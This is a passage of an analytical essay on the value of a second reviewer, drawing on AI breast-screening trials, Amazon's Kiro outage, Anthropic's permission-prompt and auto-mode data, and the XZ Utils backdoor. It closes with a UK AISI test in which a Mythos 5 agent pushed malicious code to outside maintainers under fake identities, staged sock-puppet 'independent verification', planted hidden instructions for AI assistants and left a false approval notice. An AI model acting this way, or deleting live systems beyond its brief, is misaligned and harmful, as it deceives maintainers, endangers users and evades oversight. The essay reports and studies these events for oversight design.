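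British centres call this last step arbitration. Some arbitrate only when the readers disagree, while others also arbitrate when both want a recall. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2021), in *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021*, surveyed 49 British units and recommended blind double reading, partly because it shows how well each reader performs.

*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* shows roughly what a second reader adds. First readers caught 63.5% of cancers and second readers 67.8%. With arbitration, the two together caught 74.0% and raised no more false alarms than the first readers alone.

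Both readers probably missed about 24% of cancers, twice the 12% expected if their misses were independent. This estimate assumes that only disagreements went to arbitration, where arbitrators upheld 91.2% of the cancers they saw. Let b be the share of cancers that both readers caught and d the share that only one caught. The two readers' detection rates add up to 2b + d = 131.3%, and the detection rate after arbitration was b + 0.912d = 74.0%. Solving these equations gives b ≈ 55.5% and d ≈ 20.3%, which leaves about 24% that both readers missed and implies a correlation of about 0.55 between their misses.

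This is far above the figure of about 0.07 implied by Cymek's blind search for letters in simulated mammograms. The difference could arise even if the second readers did not defer to the first, because Cymek's targets were all present in the images, whereas some cancers are too faint for anyone to see at screening or have not yet developed.

### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled women at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. According to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with an AI system called Transpara. The sixteen radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

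Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid these marks until the radiologist switched them on at the end of the reading. A radiologist in either group, including one reading alone, could send a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues.

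The last three rows of the table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a screening found nothing, either before the woman's next screening or within two years of her last one.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
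| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women not recalled | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The interval-cancer rate matters most for safety because it measures cancers that the screening missed. It was 12% lower with AI, but chance could explain the difference. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers, and the upper end of that range is just below the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate.

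Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment that some women never needed. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless, which is somewhat reassuring.

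MASAI also had no group in which two radiologists both used the AI. It shows that one radiologist with AI did at least as well as two without it, but not whether adding a second radiologist to the AI would have improved the results.

### Germany and Britain

Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom worked for the software's maker, Vara, studied a much larger programme in which AI supported the two readers instead of replacing one. The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

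Vara's software labelled clearly unsuspicious examinations "normal" in the worklist. It also had a "safety net" that showed an alert if a radiologist had just passed an examination the software rated highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They spent 43% less time on examinations labelled "normal" than on the others. Some of this difference is sensible, because easy images take less time anyway, but they may also have looked less carefully because the label reassured them.

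In Aberdeen, de Vries, Lip and colleagues kept the AI's opinion hidden until the ordinary double reading of 10,889 women was complete (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 2026). The software then flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had not recalled. Reviewers took a second look, recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers beyond the 106 that double reading had found. Because the software could add a review but never cancel one, its errors could waste time and cause needless recalls but could not hide a cancer that the readers had caught.

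De Vries and colleagues also simulated a workflow in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman was healthy. Combined with the extra review, this would have cut readings by up to 31% and missed none of the cancers that double reading found. But a simulation can't show whether first readers would become less careful once they knew that nobody else would look.

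### When the software is wrong

Several experiments have tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice from AI. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion with the help of a supposed AI system. The first ten mammograms came with correct suggestions, but 12 of the next 40 came with wrong ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a later experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 examinations with AI ratings, 30% of which the researchers had secretly shifted by one category.

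| Radiologists' experience | Dratsch: correct ratings when the advice was right | Dratsch: correct ratings when it was wrong | Pesapane: followed wrong advice shown before their own reading | Pesapane: changed their reading to match wrong advice shown afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Medium | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36.7% | 35.0% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 30.0% | 28.3% |

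(The medium figures for Pesapane's experiment are calculated from its totals.)

Experience helped in both experiments, but even the most experienced radiologists often followed bad advice. Mitchell and colleagues' remedy is for radiologists to judge first and see the AI's advice afterwards. This made little difference in Milan (see Pesapane's last column), because the radiologists could still change their minds. The first reading probably needs to affect what happens to the case even if the radiologist later changes it, for example by sending the case to a colleague whenever that reading and the AI disagree. Heatmaps that showed which areas had influenced the AI cut both kinds of error by about half, but the radiologists used them in the last of three rounds, so practice may have contributed.

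Both experiments used invented errors, but *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used real errors made by a commercial product. Ten British readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. On 14 cancers that the software had failed to mark, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On 14 healthy women whom the software had wrongly marked, readers raised fewer false alarms with AI than without it. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a healthy woman's images without AI, but only two did so with it, even though the software had put three marks on them. The software's highest score for those images was 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

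The readers may therefore have become less inclined to recall anyone, in addition to trusting the software on particular images. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found a similar shift in a test with 758 examinations, half of them with cancer. With AI support, the share of cancers radiologists detected fell from 84% to 78%, while the share of healthy women they correctly passed rose from 67% to 85%. MASAI's designers wanted a version of this effect, and showed radiologists the risk score to reduce false alarms on low-risk examinations and missed cancers on high-risk ones. But an examination with a low score gets only one reader, who has a reason to expect no cancer even when there is one.

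These experiments don't contradict MASAI, because they deliberately included many cases where the AI was wrong. If software marks 80% of cancers, and readers' detection of the other 20% falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in Taib's experiment, readers miss 6.4 more cancers in every 100. The marks would make up this loss if they raised detection of the marked cancers by 8 points. Average accuracy can therefore improve even as readers get worse at finding the cancers that the software misses. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, which tested real software on 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, found that readers were more accurate overall with it.

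### Correct warnings that reviewers rejected

Radiologists also reject much of the software's advice. In MASAI, the software labelled about 1% of examinations extra-high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall the women concerned unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, measured the effect of such rejections. In past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres, they replaced the second reader's opinion with that of an AI system made by Google, which employed some of the researchers. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated the cases as they would at work. The researchers knew from more than three years of follow-up which women later turned out to have cancer.

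After arbitration, the AI version performed about as well as two human readers, with 46% fewer ordinary readings, but by then it had lost most of an early advantage. The table shows how many cancers each version flagged that the original screening had missed.

| Cancers missed by the original screening | Two human readers: flagged by either | Two human readers: after arbitration | Human and AI: flagged by either | Human and AI: after arbitration |
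|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The arbitrators overruled 93 of the AI's correct recalls and 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms. For 36 of the 84 overruled cancers with a known location, the AI had marked the wrong place. Accepting all the flags they rejected would have meant recalling about 25 healthy women for each additional woman with cancer, compared with about four under the existing procedure. The arbitrators' scepticism was therefore mostly justified. But a reviewer with different blind spots adds little if the people who settle disagreements can't tell its correct warnings from its false ones. The software gave them little help with this because it did not explain its marks and had not compared the images with the woman's earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators often relied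 on.

Using AI also shifted some of the work to arbitration. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the other. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time still fell by 36% and 44% respectively, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading.

### Why the merged role can work here

Screening programmes can measure the software's errors because biopsies show which recalled women have cancer, and cancer registries later reveal many of the cases that screening missed. Warren and colleagues knew how often the AI was right before anyone relied on it. Few organisations that use a second approver know how often their human reviewers are right.

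The software and the radiologists also tend to miss different cancers. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, found that Transpara gave its highest score to about 45% of interval cancers, all of which radiologists had cleared. That is far better than chance, since the software is designed to give that score to about 10% of all examinations. The correlation in the earlier formula may well be lower between a radiologist's misses and the software's than between two radiologists' misses, at least when the radiologist has not seen the software's score.

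The software also does nothing to persuade radiologists to accept its answer. It gives every reader the same score and marks, and cannot add an argument when a radiologist hesitates. A wrong score could still mislead radiologists in the trials, but the system had not learned which wrong scores they were most likely to believe.

Measured error rates go out of date. Warren and colleagues cite a case in which an upgrade to X-ray equipment changed an AI system's performance. The Aberdeen centre paused such upgrades during its study. Even so, the software flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, and the centre had no time for the recalibration the vendor recommended. The software also rejected about a tenth of the Aberdeen examinations because they fell outside its intended use, and those women still needed two human readers.

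### What is missing with a general-purpose agent

A general-purpose agent does many kinds of work, so no single error rate describes it, and it has no fixed list of cases to hand back to people. Even for a single task, measuring the effect of removing a reviewer takes many cases. MASAI's planners calculated that they needed 100,000 women. The company in the payment example, with 300 transfers a day, would need 333 working days to collect that many transfers, and by then it would probably have replaced the model behind its agent. Researchers were also already testing a newer version of Transpara by the time MASAI's interval-cancer results appeared.

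Follow-up is also much less reliable than in breast screening. A supplier who never received $80,000 will complain, but an agent's copying of confidential files to the wrong place may go unnoticed. Without something like a cancer registry, a company may mistake undiscovered errors for a low error rate.

The reviewer is also more likely to share the agent's errors, because the agent supplies explanations, like the fluent note about the supplier's new bank, and can rewrite them when a reviewer objects. If its training rewarded finished tasks, and finishing them required approval, it may have learned to write reasons that people accept. Fraudsters can also test which invoices an agent will pass, a problem that breast screening doesn't have because tumours don't adapt to the software.

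Some narrow jobs could still meet most of the conditions. Matching invoices to orders, for example, is repetitive, and a company could check the results against later complaints and bank records. It could then assign one approver to routine payments and two to risky ones, much as MASAI did. But the agent should not decide which payments are risky, because one wrong judgment could both create a bad payment and exempt it from the second check. The company could instead classify payments as risky based on their amount or a recent change of account number. It could also send a random sample of the remaining payments to two approvers who don't see each other's decisions.

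## Coding agents whose operator is also the reviewer

In software development, companies already let general-purpose agents act on working systems. A developer describes a task, and the agent edits files and runs commands until it has finished. The same developer usually also approves the commands, and so checks work they want finished. Many companies add peer review, in which another engineer examines a change before it reaches production, the live systems that customers use. A disputed outage at Amazon raised the question of what happens when an agent's work skips peer review. Data from the AI company Anthropic then suggested that the developer's own approval catches very little.

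### The December 2025 disruption at Amazon Web Services

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. The agent was Kiro, AWS's own coding tool. Amazon replied the next day that the newspaper had the cause wrong. The table compares the newspaper's account, as relayed in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, with Amazon's published reply and its statement to The Stack.

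| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | An engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected |
| Effect | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use | A brief interruption to one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, with no customer enquiries |
| Cause | The agent had its operator's permissions, and no second person had to approve | User error in the access settings, which could happen with any tool or by hand |
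| Other events | A second outage, involving the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

The newspaper relied on anonymous sources. Amazon has the full record, but it also has a commercial reason to protect Kiro, which it sells. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a live environment.

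The two explanations are compatible. Narrower permissions would have prevented the agent from deleting the environment, and the broad permissions would have done no harm if the agent had chosen a less destructive fix. Neither explanation mentions a second person approving the change, and Amazon responded by requiring that approval.

### How two roles become one

According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them. Changes made with these tools would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in these cases they did not. Nobody has explained publicly why, but treating an agent as an extension of its operator can merge the roles of operator and reviewer.

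Suppose an engineer wants to delete and rebuild a faulty live system. Without an agent, she works out the steps and a colleague reads them before she runs them, so two people have thought about the deletion. With an agent, the software works out the steps and she becomes the natural reviewer. But if the company counts the agent's actions as her own, its records show only an engineer making a change she was authorised to make. She is then formally the author of a plan she may not have read, and also the only person in a position to review it. If she leaves the agent to work alone, nobody reviews the plan.

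A company that lets an experienced engineer delete a live system relies on her to know when she shouldn't. An agent with the same permissions may lack that judgment. AWS warns in its security guidance that excessive privileges are more dangerous with agents, because they work faster and at a larger scale than people.

Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the engineer approved the deletion when asked or had set Kiro to proceed without asking. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Even if Kiro had asked, the engineer approving the deletion would have been the person who wanted the problem fixed. Like the lone operator in Uber's test car, that engineer had no colleague in a position to notice a lapse.

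Amazon now gives each agent its own identity and logs that it acted on behalf of a named person, who remains responsible for what it does. Eric Brandwine, a senior Amazon security engineer, described the system in an interview covered in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. Amazon also limits each agent's privileges, so an agent need not inherit all of its operator's. That limit could stop a deletion, while the logs only help an auditor afterwards.

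Brandwine also described agents that fixate on deleting and recreating a database when asked to upgrade it, even though nobody has given them malicious instructions. The Financial Times reported similar behaviour, so a reviewer of such work would have a specific danger to check for.

### Peer review at Amazon after the outage

Amazon said its new safeguards included "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack pointed out that the company had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If a colleague approves only the engineer's access to the live system, the engineer may be the only person who sees the commands the agent then runs. In the payment example, this would be like having the finance manager approve the clerk's bank login instead of the $80,000 transfer.

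A separate dispute followed in March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

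*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) also relays the Financial Times' claim that a document for an internal meeting originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen two versions of the document.

Other reports, based on internal documents, describe a broader rule. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that for 90 days, engineers working on about 335 critical retail systems had to have two people review their changes. The rule reportedly applied whether or not an engineer had used AI, so it may be consistent with Amazon's denial. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* also reports Amazon's statement that senior engineers do not have to sign off every AI-assisted change by junior colleagues.

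The documents also suggest that adding a rule may not be enough. According to NDTV, an outage on 5 March, which reportedly led to 6.3 million lost orders, followed a change that someone had put into production without the formal documentation and approval process. If so, Amazon already had an approval process for such changes, but its software let people skip it.

Extra reviews also require more staff. Amazon had announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts since October 2025, although nobody has shown that the cuts contributed to the outages. Agents also keep adding code that needs review. Alphabet's finance chief told investors in February 2026 that agents wrote about half of the company's code, The Stack reports. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that the volume may overwhelm human testers, who will then turn to AI for help.

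### What developers check

In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 17 experienced developers said they planned tasks with an agent and reviewed the code it produced, but rarely watched it work. Several assumed the agent had followed the agreed plan. Some found code they had not written harder to understand, and felt they had to review everything again each time the agent corrected something. Most of the developers worked at Microsoft, so those elsewhere may have different habits.

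Data on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, fit this pattern. By default, Claude Code used to ask permission before each command that could change something. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

Since most commands are safe, the 97% figure alone does not show that users were careless. A user may also reject a plan because they want a different design, without seeing any danger in it. Still, the contrast suggests that people think harder about an occasional decision that shapes the whole task than about one of several hundred small requests.

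Approval fatigue would help explain this. Brandwine compares approvers to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day and, after weeks of false ones, misses a real emergency. He says people asked to approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Many users had stopped reviewing individual commands altogether. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off.

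### The permission-prompt study

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure how many dangerous commands people stop. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a language model allows or blocks each action in place of the user.

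The table shows how the two sets of decisions overlapped. Anthropic published the totals and the figures of 800 and 6. Subtraction gives the other two figures.

| | Automated check stopped the command | Automated check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check stopped 89%. Even if the testers' errors were fully independent, about 15 such testers would each have to review every command to match the automated check.

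Using both the testers and the automated check would have helped very little. Of the 116 commands that the check missed, the testers stopped 6, or 5%, well below their overall rate of 13.6%. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, a gain of 0.6 percentage points in detection. If their misses had been independent, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116, for a gain of 1.5 points. The real gain might be smaller than 0.6 points, because a person who knows that software has already checked a command may look at it less carefully.

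The formula for two reviewers' shared misses needs a small change here, because the testers and the software missed very different shares. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general version. With miss rates m₁ and m₂, both reviewers miss a share

m₁m₂ + r·√(m₁(1−m₁)·m₂(1−m₂))

For Anthropic's figures, r is about 0.09. This is a stronger correlation than it looks, because the testers missed 86% of the commands and the software 11%, and with rates so far apart r cannot exceed about 0.14. It would reach that maximum if the testers caught none of the commands that the software missed. The actual correlation is about 62% of the maximum, and it removes 62% of the gain that independent testers would have provided. The misses were probably correlated because the commands the software missed looked more innocent to everyone.

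Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because even fresh testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands. Shorter sessions would not have prevented most of them. The testers may not have understood the commands, or may have treated the prompt as a formality from the start.

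Having a person review the commands that pass the automated check also takes a great deal of attention. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous and the check blocks 89% of those. About one in 9,000 of the commands that reach the person is then dangerous. A person who catches 5% of the dangerous ones would stop one for roughly every 180,000 commands reviewed.

### Limits of the comparison

The testers had no code of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than a developer working on a real project, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The study also provides little evidence about how well a second engineer would review one important change.

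Anthropic did not say how many different dangerous commands it used. If there were only a few, the 116 misses could come from two or three of them, and the low overlap might not extend to other kinds of danger. It also did not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. Testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, in which case some of the fall from 17% to 5% reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

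Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is also weak. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and a model graded the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

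Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. An agent that doesn't wait for approval can work longer and do more paid work. The company made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. This interest doesn't make the study wrong, but a company without it would have had more reason to include a group of careful reviewers.

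Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a less favourable comparison. In a test of an earlier version, the automated check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Anthropic's agents had really attempted. The post says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for a user who carefully approves every action. Some of the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused permission, so attentive people had stopped some real dangers, but we can't tell from this how often they did so.

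### When a model replaces the person

Auto mode replaces the operator's approval with another model's judgment. This removes operator fatigue from the review, and Anthropic found that the automated check performed equally well however long the session lasted. Auto mode also separates the reviewer from the person who wants the task finished. But the second model may make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews.

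Anthropic tried to limit one source of shared error by hiding the agent's explanations from the checker, so that the agent cannot persuade it that a dangerous action is safe. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. In tests, it did worse when it also saw the agent's messages and the results of the agent's earlier actions. In the payment example, the checker would not see the agent's fluent note about the supplier's new bank.

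Withholding explanations does not remove blind spots that two models both acquired in training. When Anthropic described the system, the checker ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same company as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer or base architecture, and when the models are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable, so better models may make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

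Even models from different companies can have strongly correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research usually found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human figures come from different studies, though, and some of the shared error was unavoidable because nobody could have foreseen certain outcomes. Approving a command is also a different task from forecasting.

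Using a checker from another developer may achieve little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge whether claims were true, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. They used two methods to read the models' judgments from internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

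A company that switches to a less accurate checker for the sake of diversity can end up with more shared errors, because these depend on the checker's own error rate as well as on the correlation between the models' errors. Adding more models also has limited value. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

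All these models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that errors may overlap more when one model checks another's work. Anthropic's figures may reflect this, since the checker missed 11% of the commands planted in the tester study but 17% of the actions that agents had really attempted. An agent that attempts a dangerous action has already failed to treat the danger as a reason to stop, and a similar model might well make the same mistake. But there were only 52 real actions, and the software versions differed, so the gap could easily be chance.

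### Checking the checker

Someone still has to find out how often the automated check fails. The user is badly placed to do so, because dangerous actions that the check allows go ahead without a prompt. Claude Code involves the user again only in certain cases, such as after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Since the check has objected in these cases, the user is more likely to discover false alarms than misses.

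Tests with planted faults are more informative. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, Apollo tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across both groups fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks make this better evidence than a test Anthropic could have prepared for. But artificial attacks may differ from an agent's ordinary mistakes, and each new version of the agent or the checker will need new tests.

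Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and if two models do this, they share that error. In the models' written answers, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors. It cannot find the rest, because a model that says 61 is larger than 72 and denies that it is smaller does not contradict itself.

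Fixed rules provide a check that does not depend on a model's judgment. Amazon has some that prohibit destructive actions outright, and the executive responsible for its retail systems promised "both deterministic and agentic safeguards" after the March outages. A deterministic rule gives the same result every time, regardless of any explanation, but it covers only dangers that someone anticipated.

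Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In a case like the December disruption, that would leave the operator as the only human reviewer. A colleague who had not set the task would be a better reviewer, and a company could spare one for the few changes that delete or replace a live system. The colleague should see the exact commands before the agent runs them, because an agent may depart from a plan its operator has approved.

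## False identities used to press software maintainers

Open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, also relies on a second reviewer. A contributor proposes a change, and a maintainer, who controls the official version, decides whether to include it. Many maintainers are volunteers who have never met their contributors, so they can't easily tell whether five accounts belong to five people. Between 2022 and 2024 an attacker exploited this to put a backdoor into XZ Utils, compression tools included in many versions of the Linux operating system. In July 2026 an AI agent tried something similar during a British government test, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

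### The XZ Utils backdoor

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses public emails and code records to reconstruct how an attacker using the name Jia Tan gained the power to publish a backdoor in xz. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in.

Lasse Collin, who had designed the xz file format with help from others, ran the project as an unpaid hobby. Tan sent a first, harmless change in October 2021 and several more over the next few months. In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar complained that Tan's changes were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. Another account, named Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained part of the project. Collin apologised for the delays and explained that long-term mental health problems had limited how much he could do. Ens replied with sympathy and suggested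 that Collin hand over some of the work. By the end of June Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

Kumar and Ens probably did not exist. The security journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses in the campaign had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases. Duo, a security company, thinks Collin likely felt pressured into adding a maintainer. But Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Tan in May, before most of the complaints arrived. He needed help and Tan was providing it, so the complaints may only have hastened a decision that overwork would have led to anyway.

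A second maintainer strengthens a project's checks if each has to approve the other's changes, but XZ Utils had no such requirement. While Tan was an outside contributor, Collin decided whether to include each of Tan's changes. As co-maintainer, Tan could add code without anyone's approval, according to The Intercept (2024). The promotion therefore removed the only required check on Tan's code.

In March 2023 Tan published a release for the first time and redirected reports from an automated bug-finding service to themselves. In January 2024 Tan gained control of the project's website. By then one person could write, approve and publish a change, and would receive some of the reports that might have exposed it.

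Tan published the backdoor on 24 February 2024. Part of it was in a file that came with the downloadable package but was missing from the public source code, so even a careful reader of that code would have missed it. In early March, software testers at Red Hat, a Linux company, began to see errors caused by the backdoor. Tan responded with a supposed fix, which the *Timeline* calls an effective misdirection. The invented users then returned, and an account named Hans Jansen asked Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the latest release. Other unknown addresses supported the request, and Debian adopted the release two days later.

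Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor by accident while investigating a half-second delay, according to bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor*. He alerted Debian on 28 March, 33 days after the first malicious release. He had no role in reviewing XZ Utils. He was examining how the software behaved when it ran, so the number of people who had vouched for its author made no difference.

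### The July 2026 test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was comparing two simulated computer networks in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. The table breaks these down, using a count of affected Mythos 5 runs from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

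| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent running Mythos 5, so they are not independent events. After failing to solve the task by permitted means, the agent searched for related software and chose a project whose maintainers had nothing to do with the test. It proposed a change that looked like a bug fix but contained malicious code.

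The agent then tried to get the change approved. It researched the maintainers and emailed them under invented names. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent modelled fake accounts on real people. It hid instructions in a bug report for any AI coding assistant that might read them. It also left a false notice for the next AI agent, stating that somebody had already approved the change.

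A person with no role in the project warned publicly that the code was malware. The agent denied this from one account, then used a second account to say it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Using the first account again, it thanked the second for the "independent verification". Willison (2026), a software developer's commentary on the incident, reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which the agent planned to time the second account's post "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent therefore deliberately faked the second reviewer's independence, whatever it believed about the people who would read the post.

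XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the agent called them an "honest mistake" and pretended to correct them while trying to put the malicious code back. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The published accounts don't establish whether the maintainer would have refused without the outsider's warning.

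AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. The agent briefly gained access to that environment, according to a diagram that Willison reproduces. A less cautious person might have exposed their own computer while trying to help.

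AISI's staff were not watching the runs live. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and within an hour the staff had stopped every run. The agent had posted several replies to the public warning before its run ended, so the outsider probably recognised the attack before AISI did.

### How far the test conditions explain the behaviour

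AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking. The public does not get the models in that form. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI assumed models with safety training did not need that instruction.

Some of the tasks also contained mistakes. In some runs, the instructions forbade the agent to use a network it needed for the intended solution, so the task seemed impossible within the rules. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of 10 such runs, according to XenoSpectrum. A model may be more likely to break rules when a task is impossible, but AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

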